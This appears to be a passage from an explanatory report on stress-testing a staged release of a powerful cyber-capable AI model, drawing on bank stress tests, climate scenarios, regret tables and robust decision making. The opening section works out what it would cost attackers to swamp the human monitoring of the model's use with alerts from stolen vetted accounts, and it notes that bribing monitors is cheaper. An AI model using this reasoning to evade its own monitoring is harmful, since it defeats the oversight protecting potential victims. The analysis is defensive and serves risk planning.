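Almost any system fails if the attackers have unlimited resources, so the next step is to check whether the attackers in the scenario could afford this attack. The ransomware group described earlier has $50,000. If a stolen login for a vetted account costs $4,000, the group can afford 11 of them for $44,000. If the developer hires enough staff to review 150 alerts a day, a seven-day wait requires a backlog of 1,050 alerts. Building that backlog over 20 days takes about 123 extra alerts a day, which would require 25 accounts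 and cost $100,000, twice the group's budget.

The calculation doesn't estimate how likely anyone is to try this. It also covers only one route to the failure, and bribing a member of the monitoring team would be cheaper. The developer should ask several people to look for routes independently, including people who know the staff rota and customer contracts as well as people who know the model.

### Tabletop exercises

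A tabletop exercise can test for failures that involve a decision nobody knows how to make, rather than a technical measurement. A facilitator reads out news at set times and asks the participants what they would do next. For the cyber model, the first item might be a 2 a.m. message that someone is misusing the account of a company that protects hospitals. Closing the account stops the attackers but also leaves the hospitals without their usual protection. The facilitator should ask a named person to decide within ten minutes, and a note-taker should record whether that person has the authority to do so.

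Intelligence Rising is one of the better-documented exercises about AI, though it is closer to a war game than to an emergency rehearsal. Teams play governments and AI companies while the technology advances. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) draws on facilitators' experience of running 43 games over four years. In these games, races between teams tended to destabilise the simulated world. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them hold. Cybersecurity and unexpected crises could each change the outcome dramatically.

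Forty-three games are a lot for this kind of exercise, but they don't directly show how governments behave, because the designers wrote the rules, including what a team gains by moving first, and the findings come from the facilitators' impressions. The emphasis on cybersecurity is still useful to the developer, because a plan for staged release does little good once someone has stolen the weights.

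Rehearsals in which people play their own roles give more direct evidence of whether plans work. In November 2026, a laboratory for defence, security and resilience ran a simulation that was not specifically about AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *FCA Chief Warns UK Financial Sector Not Ready for Cyber Crisis* reports that many plans organisations had designed in isolation "fell apart when put into practice", according to Nikhil Rathi, head of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Some firms could not be confident that essential services would survive, partly because they relied on suppliers they had not properly tested. The developer should therefore invite a vetted customer and its cloud provider to the exercise.

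### The Bank of England's AI exercises

The Bank of England has gone further than most public bodies in planning stress tests that involve frontier AI. It began from the position that several firms may fail at once. In her speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, told authorities to treat such simultaneous disruption as more likely than before. She also pointed out that if AI reveals many software flaws and everyone hurries to install the fixes, a bad update could itself cause a shock, as a faulty one from the security company CrowdStrike did in 2024.

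Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally. In his August 2026 *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, Bailey (2026) warned that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) quotes his call to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies".

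A simulation with Finnish payment data supports this concern. Khiaonarong, Korpinen and Islam (2025), writing for the International Monetary Fund, found that banks were most likely to run short of cash at the end of the day when an attack hit a major bank or several banks that shared a critical provider. An attack on the central payment system did less harm because that system can queue payments and settle them with less cash. A stress test that covered only the most important single target would therefore have missed the more harmful scenarios.

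The frontier AI scenario is still a plan. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reported on 28 November that the Bank of England would include one in its 2027 Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test, and that an exercise in December would examine how authorities coordinate during several AI-related incidents at once. The article attributes the plans to the Bank's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), in which the Financial Policy Committee says that more sophisticated AI agents and open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) are making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability.

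The 2026 test, now under way, covers the failure of a cloud provider. According to the Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*, systemic firms take part voluntarily and in rotation, and the Bank will publish findings in summer 2027.

The Bank of England has twice used a system-wide exploratory scenario, which examines how markets react as a whole instead of testing firms one by one. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that AI is one option for the next scenario, but the Bank has not yet decided. The current scenario, on private markets, already includes a fall in AI companies' valuations.

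| Exercise | Scenario | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber stress test 2024 | Attack on settlement | Completed, with published findings |
| Industry simulation, October 2026 | Failure of a global cloud provider | Run |
| Operational resilience stress test 2026 | Failure of a cloud provider and other suppliers | Under way; findings due in summer 2027 |
| System-wide scenario on private markets | Deep recession, with a fall in AI valuations | Under way; due to end in 2027 |
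| Coordination between authorities | Several incidents involving frontier AI | Planned for December 2026 |
| Operational resilience stress test 2027 | Includes a frontier AI scenario | Planned |
| System-wide scenario on AI | Not yet defined | Undecided |

Parliament's Treasury Committee had urged the Bank to run AI-specific stress tests and accused it of waiting to see what happened. Breeden (2026) rejected that description in an April 2026 letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. She listed the Bank's own scenario analysis and two "severe-but-plausible" scenarios of AI-assisted cyberattacks that a joint group of authorities and firms had published for firms to use. This work is real preparation, but it doesn't yet show how British finance would cope with such an attack. None of the completed exercises in the table had frontier AI as its main subject.

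#### Trading agents that move together

The Bank of England is also studying a shock that could happen without an attacker. If many investors use similar AI agents to trade, the agents may all sell at the same moment. The Bank for International Settlements' (BIS) *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market that BIS is building with the Bank of England and the German central bank. It will compare fund managers that follow fixed rules with ones based on language models, to find out which conditions make their decisions more alike. The project is under way, and its page gives no results.

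A toy example shows why the severity of such a simulation matters. Each of ten funds sells when the market's fall reaches that fund's limit, and each sale pushes the market down another half a percentage point. In a varied market, the funds' limits are 1%, 3%, 5% and so on up to 19%. In a uniform market, every fund's limit is 10%, the average of the varied limits.

After an initial fall of 5%, three funds in the varied market sell, which deepens the fall to 6.5%. No funds sell in the uniform market, so it looks safer. After an initial fall of 10%, seven funds sell in the varied market, which ends 13.5% down, while all ten sell in the uniform market, which ends 15% down. Testing only the milder shock would therefore have ranked the two markets in the wrong order.

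### What changes when the risk moves slowly

An outage has a start and an end, and everyone can agree afterwards on how well they coped. Some risks build up over years without any such event, as when a bank becomes dependent on an AI provider by handing it one more task each quarter.

To test a slow-moving risk, testers must describe a path instead of an event, with values for each quarter or year. They can't hold behaviour fixed, because people who see a danger coming will move, repair things or stop lending, and their responses change the path. The period may also be longer than any data the testers have, so they can't check the later years against experience. Banks and their supervisors have already met all these problems in climate exercises.

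#### The climate exercises of 2021 to 2024

In June 2021, the Bank of England asked the largest British banks and insurers to estimate their losses over 30 years in three scenarios. In the first, governments began to cut emissions at once. In the second, they waited until 2031 and then acted so abruptly that they caused a recession. In the third, they did nothing more, and the world was 3.3°C warmer than before industrialisation by the end. The Bank reached that temperature within the 30 years by bringing forward damage that would otherwise occur between 2050 and 2080.

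The participants assumed that their loans and investments stayed as they were at the end of 2020. This made the results comparable and easier to calculate, but it meant assuming that a bank would keep lending to the same coal company for 30 years. The Bank partly corrected for this in a second round, when it asked firms how they would respond. In May 2022, it reported that climate losses would reduce annual profits by around 10–15% on average, with large differences between firms and scenarios. The Bank did not use the results to set capital requirements.

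An average like that can make a slow risk look harmless. A bank that earns £5 billion a year and loses 10% of it to climate damage loses £15 billion over 30 years without reporting an annual loss. If it loses the same £15 billion in two years because investors suddenly lose confidence in coastal property, its losses exceed its earnings by £5 billion.

The US Federal Reserve ran a smaller pilot with the six largest American banks in 2023 and published its findings in May 2024. To test a sudden shock, the banks estimated how a severe hurricane in the north-east would affect their property loans over one year. To test a slow-moving risk, they compared ten years of current policies with ten years on a path to net-zero emissions by 2050. The banks used very different methods and often lacked basic data on buildings and insurance. As in Britain, the results did not affect how much capital the banks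 had to hold.

Many critics thought such scenarios far too mild. *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios* (2023), by the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries and the University of Exeter, argued that some of the models in use predicted implausibly small economic losses in a much hotter world. Those models left out migration, conflict and tipping points such as the collapse of an ice sheet. In 2022, the FSB and the NGFS, the network of central banks whose later scenarios relied on the retracted climate study, reviewed exercises from many countries. They warned that the reported losses were probably too low because most exercises omitted sudden changes in the climate and the effects of firms' responses on one another.

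Supervisors could reply that these were first attempts, meant to reveal missing data and teach banks how to do the analysis. The American pilot did that well, and a much more extreme scenario might have given the banks an excuse to dismiss it. But a figure such as 10–15% of profits soon circulates without that explanation, and people read it as an estimate of how bad climate change could be for banks. A developer should either include a scenario severe enough to cause a failure or say plainly that it did not look for one.

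### Path one: dangerous capability spreads to open-weight models

Even if the developer keeps its cyber model behind filters and vetting, another organisation may later publish the weights of an equally capable model, which criminals can then run unmonitored. AISI estimated in July 2026 that two leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. In a June 2026 speech, Breeden gave a similar range of four to eight months and added that attackers can break the safeguards of such models.

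Defenders can use that time to find and repair flaws, but old systems take a long time to fix. If defenders start when the frontier model appears, the length of their exposure is

exposure = repair time − open-weight lag

or zero if the lag is longer. With an assumed repair time of 12 months, the exposure lasts 12 − 7 = 5 months at best and 12 − 4 = 8 months at worst. The repair time is a guess and the lag may change, so the table varies both.

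| Repair time | 2-month lag | 4-month lag | 7-month lag | 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 month | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 months | 4 months | 2 months | 0 | 0 |
| 12 months | 10 months | 8 months | 5 months | 0 |
| 24 months | 22 months | 20 months | 17 months | 12 months |

Shortening the repair time by a month reduces exposure by the same amount as lengthening the lag by a month, until exposure reaches zero. Defenders have much more influence over the repair time, because no single company controls when others publish their weights.

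The length of the exposure understates the value of faster repairs, because defenders fix systems gradually. If they repair 1,000 systems at a steady rate over 12 months, about 667 still have flaws when the open-weight model arrives after four months. The number falls to zero over the next eight months, which adds up to about 2,670 system-months of exposure. If they finish in six months instead, only about 333 systems still have flaws after four months, and the total exposure falls by seven-eighths, to about 330 system-months.

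#### Why there may be no end to the exposure

So far, the path contains only one frontier model. Suppose a new one appears every six months and finds flaws that the last one missed. With a repair time of 12 months and a lag of four, each generation of flaws leaves defenders exposed for eight months. Because this is longer than the gap between models, the exposure never ends, and for two months in every six, attackers can exploit two generations of flaws at once. With a seven-month lag, defenders get one safe month in every six. A test that followed a single model for a year would show the danger ending, even though attackers could already exploit the next model's flaws or would soon be able to.

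The responses of defenders and attackers can lengthen or shorten the exposure. Breeden points out that attackers can study a published repair to discover the flaw it fixes. They then don't need to wait for an open-weight model, and each firm is exposed from the day the repair comes out until it installs it. A vetted security company that finds 500 flaws in its first month could therefore do harm by publishing all the repairs at once, if small firms can install only a few each week. But criminals may also need time to build tools around a new open-weight model. If they take three months, the exposure in the main example falls from 5–8 months to 2–5 months.

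The path also affects the release decision. Vetted defenders start at once under staged release but wait at least three months under "not yet". If other developers' models give defenders no equivalent help and the open-weight models arrive on the same date, the repairs finish three months later and the exposure grows to 8–11 months. "Not yet" leads to less exposure than staged release only if it delays the open-weight models by more than three months, for example because their makers can't train them on the cyber model's answers. The developer can't know how long that delay would be.

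Following the climate exercises, the developer should add a sudden shock to this slow path. For example, someone might steal the cyber model's weights and publish them a month after the first vetted customers get access. The lag would then be one month and the exposure 11 months, regardless of the lag AISI measured for other models. The estimate of 4–7 months is also based on two models and a set of test tasks, so it may not match the lag in real attacks on old hospital computers. The developer should recalculate the path whenever AISI publishes a new figure, and a shrinking lag is an obvious choice for a warning sign that triggers a change of plan.

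### Path two: many firms come to depend on a few AI providers

In October 2026, the Bank of England and the FCA published a survey of AI in British finance. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 respondents used AI, compared with 75% in 2024, although the two surveys are not strictly comparable. Of the 105 that answered the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people still make and carry out.

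Regulators are only beginning to treat AI companies as critical suppliers. In 2025, the European Union named 19 critical technology providers for its financial sector, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Reuters' *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* reports that none of them specialises in AI, though officials expect to add one that does. It also reports outages that lasted several hours at Google Cloud in October and 24 hours at Microsoft in November.

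The developer or regulator can turn this into a stress test by imposing the same 24-hour outage at several points along the path. Suppose a bank has 1,000 suspicious payments to check every day, and its staff can work 10% faster than usual in an emergency. All the figures are invented.

| Year | Checked by AI | Checked by staff | Staff capacity in an emergency | Unchecked after a 24-hour outage |
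|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 800 | 880 | 120 |
| 3 | 500 | 500 | 550 | 450 |
| 5 | 800 | 200 | 220 | 780 |

An outage in the fifth year leaves more than six times as many payments unchecked as the same outage in the first, even though the provider is no less reliable. The bank could measure this slow change without waiting for an outage by having its staff work without AI for one day each year and recording how many payments they check.

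Most banks will answer that they would switch to another provider. Suppose one provider handles 60% of the sector's AI work and a rival handles 40%, and the rival could take on a quarter more than it does now. If the larger provider fails, the rival can absorb only another 10% of the sector's work, one-sixth of what the larger one was doing. A bank that tests its switch alone, at a quiet time, will find that it works. The test has to involve all the larger provider's customers at once, or the testers have to add up the banks' plans and compare the total with the rival's spare capacity.

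Breeden asks whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions, as Ukrainian banks have prepared to do since 2022, or whether key firms should keep completely separate systems in reserve. Either would be expensive, and a stress test that covers one firm at a time will always make the expense look unnecessary.

The two slow paths are also more dangerous together. If an AI provider fails, defenders who rely on its hosted model to find and repair flaws lose that help, while criminals with a downloaded model can keep using it. In the example with 1,000 old systems, a two-month halt in repairs delays completion from 12 months to 14 and extends the worst-case exposure from eight months to ten. A severe but plausible scenario for the sector would therefore include a long outage at a major AI provider in the month after a capable open-weight model is released.

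## Choosing measures that work across scenarios

The developer can now describe how staged release would turn out if someone stole the model's weights or an equally capable open-weight model arrived early. Its specialists still disagree about how likely these events are, and past records are too short to settle this. The usual way to choose between options is to multiply each possible loss by its probability, add up the results for each option, and pick the one with the lowest total. Without agreed probabilities, the developer can instead look for an option that does reasonably well whichever specialist is right.

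### A table of regrets

Three cases illustrate the idea. In the mild case, small firms repair their software quickly and few criminals start using the cyber model. In the severe case, criminals build tools around it long before most firms have repaired anything. The middle case lies between the two. The losses below are invented figures, in millions of dollars, and include the harm to victims and the cost of delay.

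| Option | Mild | Middle | Severe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release widely | 0 | 8 | 40 | 32 |
| Release in stages | 2 | 4 | 15 | 7 |
| Not yet | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6 |

Regret is the difference between the loss from the option chosen and the loss from the best option in the same scenario. In the severe case, waiting is best, with a loss of 8, so the regret is 32 for wide release and 7 for staged release. In the mild case, waiting has a regret of 6, because wide release would have caused no loss. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. By that rule, waiting is slightly better than staged release, with a largest regret of 6 rather than 7.

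The result is sensitive to small changes in the estimates. If staged release would cost $13 million in the severe case instead of $15 million, its largest regret would fall to $5 million and it would become the preferred option. Nobody can estimate the damage from an unprecedented crime wave to within $2 million, so the developer shouldn't base the decision on either ranking alone.

Other rules can lead to a different choice. Choosing the option with the smallest worst loss favours waiting. Giving the three cases equal weight also favours waiting, but only narrowly, with an average loss of $6.7 million against $7 million. A third rule is to choose the option whose loss stays within an acceptable limit in the most cases. With a limit of $5 million, that option is staging, which meets the limit in two of the three cases. With a limit of $10 million, it is waiting, which meets the limit in all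 three. A developer that picks its rule after seeing the table can therefore justify either choice, which is a good reason to write the rule into the decision statement.

### Which side of a threshold

The developer can also use the table to work out how likely the severe case would have to be to change the decision. Leave out the middle case for now, and let p be the probability of the severe case. The expected losses are then:

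- **Release widely:** 40p
- **Release in stages:** 2(1 − p) + 15p = 2 + 13p
- **Not yet:** 6(1 − p) + 8p = 6 + 2p

Wide and staged release have the same expected loss when 27p = 2, or p is about 7%. Staged release and waiting have the same expected loss when 11p = 4, or p is about 36%. Between these two probabilities, staged release has the lowest expected loss.

The same method works when the middle case is included again, but the thresholds change. If the middle case has a 40% chance, staging is better than wide release however unlikely the severe case is, and better than waiting unless the severe case has more than a 29% chance.

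As with the multiplier for ransomware losses, specialists only need to say whether the probability of the severe case is above or below a threshold, which is much easier than estimating it. If one says 10% and another says 30%, both should choose staging, because both figures are below the threshold of one in three. A specialist who couldn't justify choosing 15% over 20% may still have good reasons to think the probability is below one in three.

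Choosing the wrong option near a threshold also costs little. At a probability of 36%, staging and waiting each cost about $6.7 million. If the true probability is 45%, staging costs about $1 million more than necessary. But wide release at a true probability of 36% costs nearly $8 million more than necessary.

The thresholds depend on the losses in the table, but they are less sensitive to them than the regret ranking is. Changing the staged loss from 15 to 13 reverses the choice under Savage's rule. It also moves the upper threshold from 36% to 44%, but this doesn't change the choice for anyone who thinks the severe case has a 20% chance.

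### Running the options through many futures

Three cases can't represent everything that might go wrong. Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed a fuller method, robust decision making, that uses a computer to examine far more. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) describes it as a way to identify potentially robust strategies, find their vulnerabilities and evaluate the trade-offs among them. A robust strategy is one that performs well, compared with the alternatives, over a wide range of plausible futures. The method goes as follows:

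1. List the options, the uncertainties, the relationships that connect them to results, and the measures of success.
2. Calculate how each option performs in hundreds or thousands of futures. Each future is a different combination of values for the uncertain quantities.
3. Find the conditions under which each option fails to meet its goals.
4. Compare what each option gains and loses under those conditions.
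5. Revise the options to deal with their weaknesses, and run the calculation again.

For the cyber model, the main uncertainties might be how long small firms take to repair their software, how far open-weight models lag behind, what share of criminals get past the vetting, and how much the model multiplies the losses they cause. Five values for each give 625 futures, and testing three options in every future takes 1,875 calculations. The relationships are formulas like the ones for expected loss and exposure. The measures of success don't all have to be in dollars. If people disagree about how to weigh stolen money against a closed hospital, the developer can report the two separately and see whether the disagreement affects the choice.

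In an ordinary analysis, people must agree on the assumptions before they can rank the options. With this method, they examine the options first and debate only the assumptions that would change the ranking. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, warns that seeking predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous for problems as complex as climate change.

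An early application shows how this can produce a definite recommendation. In 2000, Robalino and Lempert compared four policies on greenhouse gases: a carbon tax, a subsidy for low-carbon technology, both, and neither. Their model had thirty uncertain inputs. They used a computer to search for futures that were as different as possible but still reproduced the economic record from 1950 to 2000, and found 1,611. Emissions in the middle of this century varied by up to a factor of ten across these futures.

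The tax alone did best if new technology spread easily and climate change did little damage. Otherwise, the tax and subsidy together did best. The tax alone lost by a lot when it came second, but the combination lost by only a little. Someone who expected little climate damage could therefore accept the combination, since it would do only slightly worse if they were right and would avoid a large loss if they were wrong. Robalino and Lempert then had a computer search for counterexamples among the inputs they had not yet explored. The search ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none.

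The method has limits. If the probabilities are well known, as they are for staff clicking on phishing emails, minimising the expected loss is simpler and better. If there are few options, none may be robust, so the revising step is important for a developer with only three. Building the computer model is also often too expensive. A developer with six weeks might reasonably stop at a table like the one above and spend the remaining time improving the options.

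### Finding the conditions under which an option fails

A chief executive cannot do much with a list of failures among 625 futures. Bryant and Lempert (2010), in *Thinking inside the box*, describe scenario discovery, a computer-assisted technique that turns such a list into a few short descriptions. A scenario here is a region of the possible futures in which a policy performs badly. Scenario discovery derives these scenarios from the test results, whereas scenario writers usually choose their stories before testing the policy.

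Suppose staged release "fails" if it leads to losses above $10 million, and that it fails in 125 of the 625 futures. An algorithm searches for simple conditions that most of the failures share. It might find that staging tends to fail when small firms take more than 12 months to repair their software and at least 10% of criminals get past the vetting. If 100 futures meet both conditions and staging fails in 80 of them, the density is 80%, the share of those 100 futures that are failures. The coverage is 80 ÷ 125, or 64%, the share of all failures that meet both conditions.

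Density and coverage trade off against each other. Adding a third condition, that open-weight models lag by four months or less, might cut the region to 40 futures, 38 of them failures. Density would rise to 95%, but coverage would fall to 30%, so the region would exclude most of the futures in which staging fails. A person has to decide how much coverage to give up for higher density.

The usual algorithm is the Patient Rule Induction Method, or PRIM. It starts with a box that contains every future and repeatedly cuts from one side the thin slice whose removal most raises the share of failures in what remains. It stops when the box is small, and the analyst then picks a box from the sequence. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a software tutorial modelled on Bryant and Lempert's work, starts with 882 runs that include 89 cases of interest. The first search ends in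 a box of 45 runs with perfect density, meaning that all of them are cases of interest. But the box misses about half the cases and takes six conditions to describe, which is more than most people can keep in mind.

Boxes also fit some problems badly. Exposure to open-weight models depends on the difference between the repair time and the lag, so the boundary between success and failure is diagonal, and a box with sides parallel to the axes can only approximate it. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* found that an algorithm that can cut at an angle did not outperform PRIM or another established method, although angled cuts ought to help with a boundary like this.

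For the cyber model, the invented result is useful because the developer can change one of its two conditions. The developer can't make small firms repair their software faster, at least not by March, but it can tighten the vetting and use the stress test to see who still gets through. The 125 failures are 20% of the combinations that the analysts chose to run, which doesn't mean that staging has a 20% chance of failing. If the analysts had included more values for very slow repairs, the share would have been higher with no change in the actual risk.

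### Warning signs and preset responses

Staged release lets the developer change course later, an advantage that the regret table does not include. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out a way to plan such changes in advance, using water management in the Rhine delta as its example. Planners commit to some actions now and specify what information to monitor (signposts) and the values at which a prepared response begins (triggers).

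Each action also has a "sell-by date", after which it no longer meets its objective. The date depends on the scenario, so planners give a range. A dyke might be adequate for about 50 years, but for only 40 if the sea rises quickly. Vetted access to the cyber model gives defenders a head start until criminals can run something equivalent. The AI Security Institute's estimate of the open-weight lag implies that this takes four to seven months. The developer plans four months of vetted access, so in the worst case the head start ends on the day of the wide release.

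Haasnoot and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response: defending the plan, correcting it, taking advantage of good news, and restarting the analysis. The table gives an invented example of each.

| Warning sign | Trigger | Preset response | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of the oldest unread alert | Two days | Cap the number of requests from every account | Defend |
| Lag of open-weight models | Less than three months | Admit 500 more software maintainers at once | Correct |
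| Small firms that have installed urgent repairs | More than 80% | Move to wide release early | Take advantage |
| An attack that fits none of the scenarios | One | Reopen the decision | Start again |

A trigger must leave enough time to act. In the stress test, attackers who added 120 alerts a day created a seven-day wait within a week. The two-day trigger would have given the developer five days to respond, enough to bring in extra reviewers. If the attackers add 370 alerts a day, the same trigger leaves less than a day and a half. The preset response is therefore a cap on requests, which takes effect immediately.

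Suppose these arrangements reduce the loss from staged release in the severe case from 15 to 11, while false alarms add 1 to the loss in each of the other cases. The losses become 3, 5 and 11. The largest regret is then 3, half that of waiting, so the revised option wins clearly, whereas the original narrowly lost. But if only the mild and severe cases are possible, the arrangements reduce the expected loss from staged release only when the probability of the severe case is above 20%.

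All this assumes the warning arrives. An undetected criminal sets off no alert, and survey data on repairs may be months old. A company under commercial pressure may also decide that a trigger has not really been met. The developer should name the person who acts on each trigger and require a written reason from anyone who overrides it. If the warnings fail and the severe loss rises to 16, the largest regret is 8 and waiting is again the best choice.

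### Objections to deciding without probabilities

Whoever chooses the scenarios in a regret table has a lot of influence over the answer, which is an obvious weakness. Without the severe case, staging wins with a maximum regret of 2. Adding a catastrophic case with losses of 400, 150 and 20 makes waiting win, whatever the other columns contain.

Adding an option that nobody would choose can also distort the result by changing which of the other options wins. In the version where staged release has a loss of 13 in the severe case, staging wins. Suppose we add a fourth option, deleting the model, with losses of 20, 20 and 5. Nobody would choose it, since its largest regret is 20. But it reduces the lowest loss in the severe case from 8 to 5, which raises the largest regret of staging from 5 to 8. The largest regret of waiting stays at 6, so waiting now wins.

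Defenders of the approach can reply that an expected loss also depends on which scenarios the analyst includes. A computer search over wide ranges reduces the dependence on what a few writers imagine, and a deliberate search for counterexamples reduces it further. These are good answers to the charge that the scenarios are arbitrary, although someone still has to choose the ranges. Savage's rule is also sensitive to irrelevant options, a real defect for which defenders have no similar answer. The practical remedy is to rerun the table without each option and each scenario in turn, and to distrust the result if the winner changes.

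The catastrophic column shows another problem, that the worst case alone can determine the choice. An analyst can always imagine a worse scenario, and a rule based on the largest regret gives it the same weight as a well-documented one. Robust decision making usually avoids this by counting the futures in which an option's regret stays below some limit. A terrible future then counts as only one failure, so it can't dominate the result, but it may also look unimportant. When a failure would be irreversible, such as the publication of the weights, the developer should set a separate limit for it.

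Perhaps the most serious complaint is that refusing to state probabilities only hides them. Calling a scenario "plausible" implies that its probability is above some minimum, and counting futures gives each one equal weight. When the table includes only the mild and severe cases, Savage's rule selects waiting, which has the lowest expected loss only if the probability of the severe case is above 36%. A company that follows the rule therefore acts as if it believed this, without anyone having to defend the figure.

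Convergence Analysis argues that an ideal AI strategy would work in every scenario, but most will work in some and not in others, so people have to judge which group of scenarios is more likely. The break-even calculation handles this fairly well because it ends with a probability threshold that people can debate. Each party can see what it would have to believe to prefer another option. The problem is worse for sets of scenarios without such a threshold, because readers then supply their own probabilities without noticing.

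### Uses in AI policy

RAND applies robust decision making to water planning, energy and coastal protection. Two AI projects use simpler versions of the method that don't run policies through a computer model.

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its detailed forecast *AI 2027*, argues in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* that anyone proposing a policy should write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. The writer should keep asking what happens next and whether each party is following its own incentives. Someone who wants to "beat China" in a race to advanced AI, for example, has to explain what the winner does in the months before China catches up. A proposal to make developers legally liable for harm may turn out to have no effect in a scenario where the danger comes from a secret model inside a company.

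The group found a flaw in its own work this way. In its draft, the United States and China agreed to pause development, but the group then realised that much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist. It added a crash programme earlier in the story to build that technology, which also changed its view of what governments should do first.

The same exercise can test staged release of the cyber model. A vetted security firm finds a flaw in popular backup software, and the maker issues a fix. Criminals work out the flaw from the fix, but a dental practice with no technical staff doesn't install it until five months later. The defenders' head start has helped the practice very little, so the proposal needs another step, such as automatic installation.

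AI Futures Project treats a story in which a policy succeeds as a minimum requirement, not as proof that the policy is good. It says relying too heavily on one scenario is perhaps the biggest risk, and it recommends policies that would also work in many others. That caution matters because the exercise involves writing a future in which the policy succeeds, whereas robust decision making involves searching for futures in which it fails. A clever advocate can write a success story for a bad policy, so a developer with time for only one of these exercises should search for failures.

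Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* describes five scenarios, each with two endings, that a government can use to test measures. The scenarios differ mainly in how quickly AI progresses and whether one developer or many lead it. In the Plateau scenario, progress levels off. In one ending, cheap open models spread widely and do little harm. In the other, an open-weight company releases a strong model with protections against malicious retraining, a research collective breaks the protections, and automated attacks overwhelm small firms and local governments. A government that relied on such protections would do well only in the first ending, and it couldn't recall the weights once it learned which ending it was in.

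The Centre for Future Generations considered attaching likelihoods to its scenarios but decided against it, to focus attention on each possibility and the decisions that lead to it. Users therefore have to work out for themselves when a scenario is out of date. The scenarios have a cut-off date of April 2025, and in one of them, Plateau, capabilities level off further by late 2026. By then, AI models were actually completing cyber exercises that the AI Security Institute had expected no model released that year to complete. Anyone testing a policy against Plateau today should at least move its dates, though the mismatch isn't a failed forecast, because the scenarios were never predictions.

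Neither project reports a test against outcomes. Twenty outside experts gave feedback on the think tank's scenarios, which helps check whether the stories are believable but doesn't show whether governments that use them choose better policies. The evidence for the older methods has a similar gap. In *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015) tested scenario discovery with behavioural experiments and interviews with decision-makers. Such studies can show whether people understand and use the results, but not whether their decisions turn out well.

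Evidence about outcomes would be hard to get in any case. Haasnoot and colleagues quote an earlier argument that following a single plan over time cannot prove that a planning method works without a competing plan to compare it with. They instead applied their method to a simulated version of the Dutch decision and concluded only that it deserved further testing and use. Similarly, if the developer of the cyber model releases it in stages and nothing bad happens, the developer will not know whether the triggers helped or whether it was in the mild case all along.

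## Validating the risk model

The developer now leans towards staged release, largely because its risk model estimates that wide release would add $22 million a year to ransomware losses. If the model is wrong, or somebody uses it for a purpose it doesn't suit, the decision may be wrong too. Bankers call this danger model risk. American bank supervisors issued broad guidance on managing it in 2011 and rewrote the guidance in 2026. An AI developer can use most of it.

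### What American supervisors ask of banks

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

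The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. They exclude simple arithmetic, such as sums in a spreadsheet, and software that only follows fixed rules.

How closely a bank should check a model depends on the model's inherent risk and materiality. Inherent risk is higher when a model is complex, makes many assumptions or uses weak data. Materiality depends on how much business relies on the model's output and what the bank uses it for, and models that help meet regulatory requirements usually count as riskier. The developer's ransomware model would rank high on both because it relies on expert guesses, it influences a release, and its results would go into the report to the EU's AI Office.

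For models that matter, the agencies describe these practices:

- Effective challenge is critical review by people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to report them and the standing to get the model changed.
- A check of conceptual soundness asks whether the design, assumptions and data make sense for the purpose.
- Outcomes analysis compares the model's output with what happened.
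- Ongoing monitoring looks for changes in the world or the data that make the model less reliable.
- An inventory lists every model in use, so that the bank can see which ones share data or assumptions.
- Documentation lets other people follow the work and track what reviewers asked for.

The agencies' guidance sets no enforceable standards, and a bank will not face criticism solely for ignoring it, although supervisors can still act against unsafe practices.

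The guidance also defines model risk in terms of financial consequences. A bank that misjudges its loans loses its own money, so it has good reason to look for mistakes. When an AI developer misjudges the risk of misuse, most of the loss falls on other people, so the developer has less reason to look and needs outside reviewers more than a bank does.

### What counts as a model

The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of scope because it is new and changing rapidly. That excludes the cyber model itself, but not a statistical model of the harm it could do. SaferAI's risk models, which draw thousands of values from probability distributions and multiply them, are the kind of model the definition describes. A written story about five criminals and a flaw in backup software is not a model in this sense because it produces no number, though a reviewer would still read it to find out where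 the assumptions came from.

Two cases are hard to classify under the guidance's definition. SaferAI used a language model to produce the estimates for eight of its nine scenarios, so the calculation fits the definition but the language model that supplied its inputs doesn't. A reviewer can't ignore those inputs, because their quality is part of the inherent risk. The developer's simplest formula, attempts times chance of success times loss, is spreadsheet arithmetic that the guidance would exempt, yet it could mislead the chief executive as badly as a simulation could. The developer should decide whether to validate something based on what depends on it.

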